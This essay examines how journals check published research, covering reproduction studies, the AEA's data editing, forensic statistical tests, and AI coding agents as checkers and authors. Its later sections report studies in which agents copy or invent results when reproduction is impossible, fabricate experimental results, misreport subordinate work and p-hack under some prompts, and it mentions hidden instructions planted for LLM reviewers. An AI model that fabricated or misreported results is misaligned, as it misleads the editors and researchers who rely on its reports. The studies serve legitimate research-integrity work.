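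Fewer claims hold up when tested with new data. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate positive results from 164 papers. The Center for Open Science reports that 49% of the papers replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Some shrinkage was likely, because the team chose only positive results and chance will have inflated some of them. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across the thirteen methods the team used.

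A journal cannot realistically ask for a second clinical trial before it publishes the first, and independent reanalysis by five people is expensive. In practice, journals mostly check only whether the code's output matches the paper.

### How many results reproduce

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) is the largest study of this question in those fields. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 papers, balanced by journal and year, published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They looked for each paper's data in the article, in repositories and on personal websites, and e-mailed the corresponding author if they found none. They obtained data for 24.0% of the papers.

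Analysts then tested 143 papers, rebuilding the dataset for some of them from public sources such as a census. A result counted as precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the original, and as approximately reproduced if the effects came within 15% of the original and any *p*-value within 0.05. Of the papers tested, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. The tolerance for *p*-values is generous, since a result reported with *p* = 0.04 could count as approximately reproduced at 0.08, although most researchers would call only 0.04 statistically significant.

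Success depended heavily on what the authors had shared. The figures for papers with shared code and for rebuilt datasets come from the Center for Open Science, which coordinated the work. The figures for papers that shared data without code come from Miske and colleagues.

| What the analysts had | At least approximately reproduced | Precisely reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 91% | 77% |
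| The authors' data but no code | about 73% | about 43% |
| Public sources from which to rebuild the data | 38% | 11% |

When analysts had only the data, they had to work out from the article how the authors had cleaned and analysed them. They often got close to the published number without matching it exactly. Even with the code, analysts could not precisely reproduce nearly a quarter of papers. About five in eight needed little more than starting the program, and the others that succeeded needed repairs first.

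The 73.5% applies only to the papers that someone could test. About 17.5% of all 600 papers were verified. The rate among the untested papers is unknown, and it could be lower if authors with tidy files are more willing to share them.

Other studies also suggest that missing data is a bigger obstacle than wrong numbers. In *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018*, Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues (2021) recovered data for 30% of 560 papers, and the chance of recovery halved every six years after publication. Where the data were usable and the analysis was clear, they estimate that 96% of results agreed with the published ones. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* reports that more than 85% of claims were reproducible in 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code.

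A journal can avoid most of this loss by collecting the files before it publishes. In Miske and colleagues' sample, data were available for 66% to 100% of papers in journals with a sharing or checking rule, compared with 16% in journals without one. Papers from journals with a rule were also more likely to reproduce precisely (65% to 72%, compared with 40%), though the evidence for this difference is weaker. Most of the rules are in economics and political science journals, so some of the gap may come from how those fields work. By mid-2025, 52% of the 62 journals required authors to share data, up from 27% in 2018, and 19% ran their own reproducibility checks, up from 3%.

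### Why a failed rerun is weak evidence of fraud

Miske and colleagues list several reasons, more ordinary than fabrication, why an editor might be unable to get a paper's numbers from its own files. The shared data may be a slightly different version of what the authors used. The software may have changed, the article may have left out a step, or the person doing the rerun may have made a mistake or given up too early.

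In *The reliability of replications*, teams tried to reproduce published results, some with the original code and others with only a description of the methods and results. Teams with the code got the same sign, and fell on the same side of the significance threshold, 95.7% of the time, compared with 89.3% for teams without it. Teams matched the original to the second decimal place less often, 76.9% of the time with the code and 48.1% without it. The teams' own mistakes and small differences in procedure explained many of the failures.

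Honest papers often fail to reproduce, so a failure raises the chance of fraud less than one might expect. Suppose that 2% of papers with shared code and data are fraudulent, and that half of those fail to reproduce even approximately. If 9% of honest papers also fail, as the 91% success rate suggests, then 10,000 papers would include 100 fraudulent failures and 882 honest ones. A failure would therefore raise the chance of fraud from 2% to about 10%. If the journal requires a precise match, 23% of honest papers fail, and a failure raises the chance of fraud to only about 4%.

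The failure rate for fraudulent papers is also probably below half, because a careful forger would make up the dataset first and run the code on it, so that everything matched. If fraudulent packages failed less often than honest ones, a failed rerun would be slight evidence of honesty. An editor who gets a different number from the paper's should therefore first ask the authors to explain it, and treat a refusal or an implausible explanation as more informative than the failure itself.

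### How a journal runs the check

The American Economic Association (AEA) has one of the best-established systems, and Vilhuber runs it as the association's data editor. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, last revised in February 2026, requires authors to provide a replication package before a paper with empirical work, simulations or experiments is accepted. The package includes the raw data, the data prepared for analysis, and all the programs that prepare the data and produce the tables and figures. For surveys and experiments, authors also supply the questionnaire or instructions, and they must register randomised trials.

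The package also needs a README file that tells an outsider how to run everything. It explains where each dataset came from and how others can get it, including the expected fee and waiting time. It lists the software and hardware the code needs and how long it takes to run. It also gives the steps in order and names the program that produces each table. Authors put the package in a repository where the data editor can open it before it becomes public.

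Undergraduates then do nearly all the checks. According to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*, Vilhuber's laboratory at Cornell University recruits a new group every four months. Each student gets about 20 hours of training, because few already know how to run other people's code, trace where data came from or report neutrally on what happened. The laboratory handles about 400 articles a year. By the data editor's count, it has written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts since 2019, or about 1.6 per manuscript.

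Each report goes back to the authors with notes on what to improve, and most papers need no more than two rounds. The system treats a package that fails at first as something to repair. This fits the evidence on honest failures, but it would also give a forger whose numbers don't match a detailed list of what to fix. However, the staff check the accuracy of the information authors provide, and a forger would have to name a plausible source for the data.

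How long a check takes depends on the package. In a trial reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams of about three researchers working without AI took 82 minutes on average to reproduce a few selected results. The organisers had already confirmed that the code would run with small changes, so a full check of an unknown package will often take longer. Some code takes so long to run that rerunning it is impractical.

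Brodeur and colleagues also cite cost estimates of about $750 per article at the AEA and an average of $365 across ten leading economics journals. At $750 each, 400 articles a year cost $300,000. The full cost is probably higher, because Cornell contributes tuition waivers and computing time. The AEA Data Editor expects the association to cut the budget in the coming years.

The AEA pays this only for papers that its editors already want to publish. Running the same check on 10,000 submissions would cost $7.5 million. Such checks can therefore protect what a journal prints, but they don't reduce the number of manuscripts that its editors and reviewers have to read first. A journal could require the package at submission and open it only for papers that pass the editor's first screening. This might deter some hasty submissions, but other authors would just attach whatever files an LLM had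 produced for them.

### When authors can't share the data

Hospital records, tax files and company data often can't go into a public repository. Under the American Economic Association's policy, authors who can't publish their data must still publish their code, keep the data for at least five years, help people who ask questions about them, and document the source with contact details. Anyone who wants to check the paper can then apply to the hospital or tax office for the data, although approval may take a long time. The association does not normally accept a promise to supply data "upon request" if the authors would decide who gets them.

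The American Economic Association's data editor asks whether the authors can provide a private copy of the data to him or to someone else who will run the code. The association also has a protocol for such third-party verification, according to its *AEA Data and Code Policies and Guidance*. An outsider with permission to use the data can confirm that the output matches, even if ordinary readers cannot.

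If nobody else can run the code, Vilhuber suggests that authors provide log files, which record each step the program ran and what it printed. A log can at least show that a table came from a different version of the program. But it is normally plain text, so a dishonest author could edit it or have an LLM write one. Miske and colleagues mention another option, a synthetic dataset that gives the same statistical results as the confidential one. Readers can use it to test the code, but because the authors designed it to give the published numbers, reproducing them is no evidence that the real data would give the same results.

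### What AI agents could do in 2024 and 2026

A journal might be able to check far more papers if a program could run the packages. Brodeur and colleagues tested this possibility at seven events in 2024, where they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams of three kinds. Human-only teams used no AI, AI-assisted teams used ChatGPT as they liked, and AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, without reading the article, code or data themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results, look for errors in the code and propose further analyses.

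| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

AI-assisted teams reproduced results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors, such as a wrongly defined variable or a faulty merge of two datasets. The AI-assisted teams may have trusted ChatGPT's reading of the code and looked less closely. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many minor errors they found.

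The 37% figure is now largely out of date because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. A person had to upload files, run code that ChatGPT could not run itself, and report what went wrong, all of which a coding agent does on its own.

In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), AI agents judged the reproducibility of 112 social-science papers, using each article and its replication package. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent was right only 36.6% of the time, and introduces a different test, SocSci-Repro-Bench. It has 221 tasks from 54 papers in political science, sociology, psychology and communication. A typical task is to run a package and report one coefficient. The team first ran every package by hand three times and kept only results that came out the same each time, so that a wrong answer would be the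 agent's fault. Ten tasks lacked some data or code, and the correct response was that the result could not be reproduced.

The agents got the packages without the articles, their titles or the authors' names. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, answered 62.1%. Many packages had missing software or file paths that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code fixed these problems every time, while Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of the tasks. The agents are unlikely to have remembered the published results. When asked to identify the papers, Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for only 11.1% of them, and it did as well on papers published after its training as on earlier ones.

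For a journal, the share of papers for which the agent got every task right matters more. This was 78.0% for Claude Code and 35.8% for Codex. All the testable results did reproduce, so even Claude Code would have wrongly reported a problem in about one paper in five. This high false alarm rate could rise with more results per paper. The benchmark has about four tasks per paper, and if each independently succeeded 93.4% of the time, all four would succeed 76% of the time, close to the observed 78.0%. With 20 results, the same calculation gives 26%, though the real drop should be smaller because errors probably cluster in difficult packages.

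### Agents that copy the answer

A checker should also report when it cannot get a result. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with the ten impossible tasks, each run three times. In one version, they added the published article to the package. In another, they also encouraged the agent to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the article's. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent correctly reported that reproduction was impossible.

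| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data only | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and the article | 63% | 90% |
| Code, data, the article and encouragement to match it | 70% | 60% |

In the failed attempts, the agents took numbers from the article, or made up plausible ones based on it, and presented them as output. Claude Code did this about as often with the encouragement as without it, so for that agent the article alone seems to have been enough to cause the behaviour. Codex did it much more often when the instructions favoured a match. Each percentage is based on only 30 attempts, so small differences between them mean little.

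The article did help with ordinary tasks, raising Claude Code's overall score from 93.4% to 94.5% and Codex's from 62.1% to 65.4%. The encouragement to match raised Codex's score further, to 74.1%, mostly because Codex stopped giving up on packages that were hard to run. An editor who chose instructions by overall accuracy alone would pick the ones that made the agent least trustworthy when data were missing.

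The simplest safeguard is to hide the published results from the agent and have an ordinary program compare them with the agent's output. A matching number is then good evidence, because an agent that has never seen the value 0.183 is unlikely to produce it by accident. The journal would also have to remove the results from the package, since authors often leave finished tables among their files. It should check the README for hidden instructions too, because some authors have planted instructions for LLM reviewers in their manuscripts.

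### Rebuilding the analysis without the code

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of separation in a harder test, on 48 economics and political science papers that people had already confirmed as reproducible. An LLM read each paper, described its methods without giving any results, and copied its tables with the numbers left blank. A second agent received only the description, the blank tables and the original data, and had to write its own programs to fill in the tables. An ordinary program then compared each cell with the published value.

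In early versions of the set-up, agents that could see the results often copied them. The final version therefore also searched for numbers that an agent had typed in instead of computing, and the team inspected suspicious runs by hand.

The study tested seven combinations of language model and agent software. The best, GPT-5.4 with an open-source program called OpenCode, got the same sign as the original paper for 91% of the regression coefficients it produced, and the worst got 75%. An agent that always guessed "positive" would have scored 68%, so 91% is less impressive than it sounds. Comparing the sizes of the coefficients is a stricter test. More than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 original standard errors of the paper's values, the usual 95% margin. The strongest agents matched more than 40% of the coefficients exactly after rounding. These figures leave out coefficients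 that an agent failed to produce, about 14% for the best one.

Results depended on the agent software as well as the model. GPT-5.4 produced both the best and the worst result in the test, each with different software. Repeated runs also disagreed. When the team ran two of the agents three times on the same 20 papers, 25% to 32% of the comparisons between runs differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. An editor who ran an agent once and got a different number from the published one could not conclude much from the difference.

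Kohler and colleagues had another LLM trace where the errors came from, and it most often attributed them to details of the analysis missing from the paper. People who audited a sample of these explanations agreed with 33 of 49 about the source of the error, so the proportions attributed to each source are rough. In one case, the article did not explain how the dataset recorded political party. One agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly guessed 200. A human reader with only the article would also have had to guess, which is a good reason for journals to ask for code as well as data.

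Rebuilding an analysis can also reveal coding mistakes that rerunning it can't. If the authors' script accidentally drops half the patients, rerunning it will drop them again, and the output will match the paper. Someone who writes a new script from the methods section will probably keep all the patients and get a different result. A journal could rerun the authors' code to check that the output matches the paper, and use a fresh analysis to look for mistakes in the code, as long as a person looks into any disagreement.

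### Whether agents make checking affordable

Agents could probably do much of the routine work. Suppose 77% of packages reproduce precisely, as in the study by Miske and colleagues, and an agent fully reproduces 78% of those, as Claude Code did. The agent would then reproduce about 60% of all packages without help. If people handled the other 40% at $750 each, the average cost would be $300 per paper, plus the cost of running the agent. This would save the AEA a worthwhile amount, but it would still be far too expensive to do for every manuscript a large journal receives.

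This estimate could be too low or too high. The models in these tests are no longer the newest, and better ones should clear more packages. But students at the AEA also check where the data came from and whether the documentation is complete, which an agent that only reruns code would not do. Running costs also vary, and in the test by Kohler and colleagues, the most accurate agent was the slowest and most expensive.

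Both teams tested agents on papers whose results were known to reproduce or whose data were missing. Neither team included papers with complete files but wrong published numbers, which are the papers a journal most wants to catch. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes ReplicatorBench, which comes closer because it includes studies that do not replicate, and agents have to recognise them. However, agents in that benchmark test claims with new data.

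Checking seems to be getting cheaper quickly, at least for papers whose evidence is a dataset and a program. In Kuhle's model, readers start to check unknown authors again when this happens. For a laboratory experiment or a set of interviews, an agent can rerun only the final analysis of the data somebody recorded.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checkable proofs in mathematics leave much less to trust. Lean is a language in which people or programs can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Lean's checker, called the kernel, is a fairly small program that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from definitions, axioms and results already checked. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof. The outcome doesn't depend on whether the author was a professor, a student or an LLM, or on how fluent the accompanying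 article is.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months, so no ordinary referee could have reviewed it. The communities certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own computer checks confirmed both this proof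 and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. People still have to make sure that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for some values of *s* is the infinite sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except 1. The function is known to be zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that for every other *s*,

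if ζ(*s*) = 0, then the real part of *s* is ½.

A small mistake in the formal version could make it trivial. Suppose someone added the condition that the real part of *s* is greater than 1. The zeta function is never zero there, so the altered statement would be true only because it applied to nothing. Lean would accept a short, correct proof of it. A mistake in the definition of the zeta function could cause a similar problem.

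A reviewer therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and check which axioms the proof uses. Lean can list the axioms automatically, so an author who added the hypothesis itself as an axiom would be easy to catch. Reading the statement and definitions takes expertise, but they are tiny compared with 17 million lines, and many other theorems use the same definitions. The reviewer may still want to know whether the result is new and whether the article explains it properly, because the kernel checks neither.

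A complete proof that passes the kernel's checks shows that someone or something found a proof of that statement. Data are different because their value depends on whether the recorded measurements were really made. A computer can confirm that 200 pairs of blood pressure readings show an average drop of five points, but not that the readings were taken from real people.

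## Invented data and reproducible but empty papers

The argument for relying on code, data and provenance records depends on invented data being hard to produce. LLMs can now write both a spreadsheet of blood pressure readings and the script that analyses it, so this premise needs testing.

A paper based on real data can also pass a rerun and still be worth very little. The team may have tried forty analyses and reported the only one that showed a five-point drop. Or it may have done everything properly and found an association that several earlier papers had already reported from the same data. Invented data, selective analysis and triviality need different checks, and shared code and data help more against some than others.

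### Fake patients on request

Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare showed in *JAMA Ophthalmology* in 2023 that a fake clinical dataset takes little effort to make. They asked GPT-4, which could run code, for data comparing two kinds of corneal transplant. It produced records for hundreds of imaginary patients in which one operation clearly worked better, although real trials had found the two about equally effective.

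The forgery was not very careful. *Nature* asked two specialists, Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu, to screen the file. Many patients had names that didn't fit their recorded sex, eyesight before surgery didn't correlate with eyesight afterwards, and a suspicious number of ages ended in 7 or 8. But a single 2023 model made these mistakes, and later models may not repeat them.

GPT-4o, released the following year, seems to have come closer to real data. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* compared the model's tables of surgical patients with VitalDB, a real dataset. GPT-4o produced realistic records from a description alone, and its records aligned closely with the real ones when the prompt included summary statistics. The purpose was legitimate, since synthetic records can stand in for confidential ones.

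Physics experiments are not much safer from invented data. In *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI*, Frolov and Kravchenko (2026) used ChatGPT to generate measurements of quantum devices. They found that it needed no specialised training data, because textbook equations describe many of the standard experiments. They also had it alter a real measurement. Changing a strip a few pixels wide made an unremarkable result look like evidence for Majorana zero modes, long-sought states that could be useful in quantum computing. They suspect that detection software would struggle to spot such a small change.

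ChatGPT did much worse at keeping a long series of measurements on one device consistent. It lost track of its earlier changes, and its memory could not hold gigabytes of data. A real experiment can leave thousands of files, each with settings, temperatures and times that have to be consistent with the other files, so Frolov and Kravchenko recommend that authors share primary data in bulk. This advice is sensible for now, but they tested a chat application, and coding agents that save their work in files and run for hours may lose track less easily.

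### Means that cannot exist

Some forensic tests need only the numbers printed in the paper. One of the simplest is GRIM (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Brown and Heathers published in 2017. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people answered a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and that the mean was 3.27. The answers must add up to a whole number, but a total of 91 gives a mean of 3.25 and a total of 92 gives 3.29, so the reported mean is impossible.

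With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 endings from .00 to .99 can occur. Someone who typed a mean at random would have a 72% chance of picking an impossible one, and five random means would all pass only about once in 580 attempts. The test loses power as the sample grows, and with 100 or more people every two-decimal mean is possible.

An impossible mean can have an innocent explanation. If two of the 28 people skipped the question, a total of 85 from the other 26 gives 3.27. If each person's score is an average over three questions, the total can include thirds, which also makes 3.27 possible. Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 psychology articles, and 36 of them contained at least one inconsistent mean. Fraud is very unlikely to be that common, so most of these were probably typing errors or missing details about the sample.

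GRIM catches people who make up a mean without making up the answers behind it. If an LLM writes 28 answers and a program averages them, the mean will always pass. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) notes that GRIM and statcheck, a program that recalculates *p*-values from the other statistics a paper reports, work well when their assumptions hold but weren't designed for papers whose tables all come from an LLM.

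### Digits, correlations and baseline tables

An editor who has the dataset can look for patterns that real measurements are unlikely to produce. In the ages of 300 adults, each final digit should appear about 30 times, so about 60 ages should end in 7 or 8, with a standard deviation of about 7. If 90 do, the excess is more than four standard deviations. Genuine data can fail this test too. Nurses reading a dial often round blood pressure to the nearest ten, so a surplus of final zeros may be a sign that the readings are real.

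Relationships between columns are harder to invent than the columns themselves. Patients with high blood pressure before treatment usually still have fairly high blood pressure afterwards. If the readings have standard deviations *s*₁ before and *s*₂ after, and the individual changes have standard deviation *d*, the correlation between the two readings is

*r* = (*s*₁² + *s*₂² − *d*²) / (2*s*₁*s*₂)

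If patients' readings have a standard deviation of 15 at each of two visits, and the changes between visits have a standard deviation of 9.5, the correlation between the two sets of readings is 0.80, which is plausible. If the changes have a standard deviation of 21, the correlation is only 0.02, about what we would expect if the two readings came from different people. Papers often print all three standard deviations, so a reader can sometimes do this check without the dataset. Survey data need a similar check, because a model can get the average answers right but the associations between answers wrong. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) reviews the evidence on averages and associations separately.

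Clinical trials also publish a baseline table, which compares the treatment groups before treatment starts. The table often gives a *p*-value for each characteristic, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance is at work. If chance alone decided who went into which group, the *p*-values for unrelated characteristics should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ten such characteristics would all have *p*-values above 0.5 in only one of every 1,024 trials. People who invent two groups may well make them too alike. But groups in an honest trial can also look too alike, because some characteristics are related, such as height and weight, and many trials deliberately balance their groups by age or sex.

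These checks have caught many forgeries, mainly when editors could see the records of individual patients. John Carlisle, an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, reported in 2021 on 526 trials submitted there. He had individual patient records for 153 of them and judged that 44% of those contained false data, compared with 2% of the trials for which he had only summaries. He was more likely to ask for records when he had doubts, so the difference exaggerates what the records alone revealed, but it still suggests that many forgers at the time had not invented convincing records for individual patients.

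LLMs have made it much easier to prepare a spreadsheet of invented data. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) explains why statistical checks can never certify that data are real. A huge number of possible datasets share any given set of averages, correlations and other summary properties, but only a tiny fraction could have come from the physical process described in the paper being checked. A model can generate data that match these properties if it is told what they are. Checks based on the physics of the measurement are harder to pass, but they require someone who knows the physics.

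Little evidence exists yet on how often any of these tests would catch a dataset generated by a late-2026 model. An editor has good reason to ask for an explanation if a dataset fails several of them, but passing them all is much weaker evidence that the data are real than it would have been in 2020.

### When agents invent results unasked

Researchers can report invented results without knowing it, because an AI agent asked to run an experiment may write up results it never obtained. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared machine-learning papers written by three coding agents with the agents' code and output. The papers disagreed with the files in 77% of cases for Kimi Code, 31% for Claude Code and 5% for Codex. Kimi Code invented results or reported comparisons it had never run, while Claude Code occasionally fabricated results when an experiment failed. Codex often presented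 its papers as pilot studies, which left less to fabricate but also gave weaker evidence.

According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), reviewers in a larger evaluation at Carnegie Mellon University found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and only three of nine agents produced any submission that passed the integrity review.

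Better supervision may prevent much of this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which people read all the code the agents had committed and the raw record of their calls to the model. They found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, and the agents had dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, but a supervising agent told to double-check their work caught every case. Two projects are too few to estimate a general rate of misreporting.

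Artefacts work well for detecting this kind of invention, because the agent has usually made no effort to hide it. Anyone who checks the files can see that a number in the paper has no matching output.

### Choosing the analysis for its result

Researchers who try many analyses and report the one that looks best are said to be *p*-hacking. Journals usually treat a *p*-value of 0.05 or less as significant, so an analysis fixed in advance will find an effect that isn't there 5% of the time. With *k* independent analyses, the chance that at least one does so is

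1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 64% for 20 analyses. Different analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower, but an agent can run hundreds in an afternoon. The blogger dyb, in *editorial screening when science is cheap*, introduces a working paper by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres with the line "Every evidence norm is secretly a cost norm." A threshold of 0.05 gave some protection when each new analysis took days of somebody's time.

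Whether agents *p*-hack depends heavily on the prompt. For *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Janet Malzahn, Samuel Asher and colleagues ran 640 sessions of Claude Code and Codex on data from four political science papers that had found little or no effect. They varied how the prompt framed the research and how hard it pushed for a significant result. The agents mostly stayed close to the published estimates and refused explicit requests to *p*-hack. But they searched for large effects when the prompt asked for an upper bound on the plausible estimates and presented this as a responsible way to report uncertainty. They had more room to do this in observational studies, which leave more choices to the analyst, than in randomised experiments.

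Agents can also report false findings when the prompt isn't manipulative. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", which many researchers would consider an ordinary request. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. Agents sometimes corrected their *p*-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because they chose which analyses to count after seeing the data.

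In these cases the shared code would run and print exactly the significant result in the paper. The numbers were fine in another study, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), which had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs each on data that 73 human teams had already analysed. When the prompt told Claude Code to look for results supporting the hypothesis, the share of runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. Claude Code had left out its rule for deciding whether the estimates supported the hypothesis. The share for Codex barely changed. A careful reader could catch this by comparing the conclusion with the tables, but a program that checks only whether the numbers match would miss it.

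Authors may not know how much an agent has steered them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial in which 50 experienced analysts each made four decisions with an agent that leaned towards one of two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and the analysts didn't know about the lean. They chose the favoured option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. An editor who asks such an author why she chose her analysis may get a fluent, sincere answer that tells him little about how she made the choice.

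One remedy takes advantage of the fact that agents, unlike people, can start again with no memory of what they did. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent many times on subsamples of the data and record how often it picks the same analysis. They divide the frequency with which it does so when the result looks favourable by the frequency overall, and call the ratio *λ*. If there is no real effect, an analysis fixed in advance gives a *p*-value of *p* or less with probability *p*. By Bayes' rule, the probability given that the agent chose this analysis is

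*λ* × *p*

An agent that chooses an analysis 30% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the result looks good, has a *λ* of 2. A reported *p*-value of 0.03 then becomes 0.06. In simulations, this correction reduced the rate of false findings to about 5%.

The test also revealed behaviour that the agents did not report. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. The test is hard for journals to use mainly because it requires the original agent and prompt, and is valid only if nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. If an author asked the agent five times and submitted the fifth answer, rerunning the agent could not reproduce that selection.

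A journal with the data could have an agent try every reasonable variation of the analysis and see whether the result survives. The statistics blogger Jessica did this with one of her own papers and found it far quicker than doing it herself or asking a graduate student (*Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, 2026). Claude Code then summarised the outcome as the share of variations that gave a significant result. She objects that this share has no clear meaning, because the variations are not a random sample of anything. Someone who understands the subject still has to decide which variations matter.

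### Real data, working code and nothing new

The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) records the diet, habits, test results and illnesses of a national sample, and anyone can download the data. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers over a decade that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, and 190 appeared in 2024 up to early October.

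A survey like this can supply a great many such papers. With 200 factors and 50 conditions, there are 10,000 pairs to test, and about 500 would be significant at the 0.05 level even if none of the factors had any effect. Researchers normally correct for this by requiring smaller *p*-values when they run more tests. Under one common method, the thirteenth-smallest of 28 *p*-values passes if it is no more than 0.05 × 13/28, or 0.023. But a paper that reports only one pair appears to need no correction. Suchak and colleagues corrected across 28 papers on depression as if one team had written them all, and only 13 of the associations remained significant. They also found papers that used only some years of the survey without a clear reason, which may mean that the researchers picked the years that gave a result.

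*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identified 411 NHANES papers that studied the same factor and condition as at least one other. Their number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182. The redundant share rose from about 0.5% to 3.8%. Three factor-condition pairs had six papers each. Repeating a study with new data can be valuable, but these papers mostly went back to the same survey. The timing suggests that LLMs contributed, although counts alone can't show who used one.

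Papers like these are likely to do well when journals ask for artefacts. The data are genuine, the code is short and standard, and an outsider can reproduce the result in minutes. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice* (2026), the political scientist Pepinsky estimates that with a dataset and its codebook he could have a draft article in ten minutes, with the statistics probably right and the interpretation probably wrong. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) describes an analysis of 651 papers that agents at one research laboratory had written from real data with no human guidance. Checking such a paper would cost far more than writing it if a journal paid $750 per check, as the American Economic Association does.

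Editors have begun to deal with triviality. The *Journal of Global Health* introduced special reporting guidelines for papers based on open datasets, and *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* lists duplicate publication and misuse of statistics among the problems they should prevent. An editor can quickly search the literature for the same factor and condition, and can ask why the authors chose that pair and how many others they tested. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) suggests practical steps to help journals and reviewers recognise formulaic manuscripts.

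These checks can't show whether a result is worth knowing, which is partly a matter of taste. Jessica worries that automated checks will lead scientists to "confuse what can be stress-tested with what is worth knowing". A journal that rewarded reproducibility above all else would encourage authors to submit more NHANES papers.

### What forgery takes in each field

The work a forger has to do depends on where the data are supposed to have come from.

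| Field | What a forger has to supply | What could expose the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Code that prints the reported results | Reading the code and running it from the beginning |
| Public survey data | An altered copy of a file that anyone can download | Comparing it with the official file |
| Wet-lab work | Images and instrument files that agree with one another | Inconsistencies in the full set of raw files, or tests on the samples |
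| Clinical trials | Individual patient records that look real | Records held by hospitals and others outside the team |

Code makes the greatest difference in simulation research, because a journal can run it to generate the results again. Without the code, a forger needs only a table of results, which LLMs will write. In a test reported in Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, Grok-4 was asked for a machine-learning paper with made-up benchmark results and supplied one, labelled as fictional. Someone who writes a simulation that produces the reported numbers has done the work. The journal still has to check that the program computes its results and doesn't just print stored ones, and some simulations, such as training a large model, cost too much to repeat.

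Authors have little reason to invent public survey data, because the real file is free and comparing a fake with it would reveal the fabrication. They can still choose their analysis for its result or report something trivial, and the NHANES papers suggest that these are the real problems.

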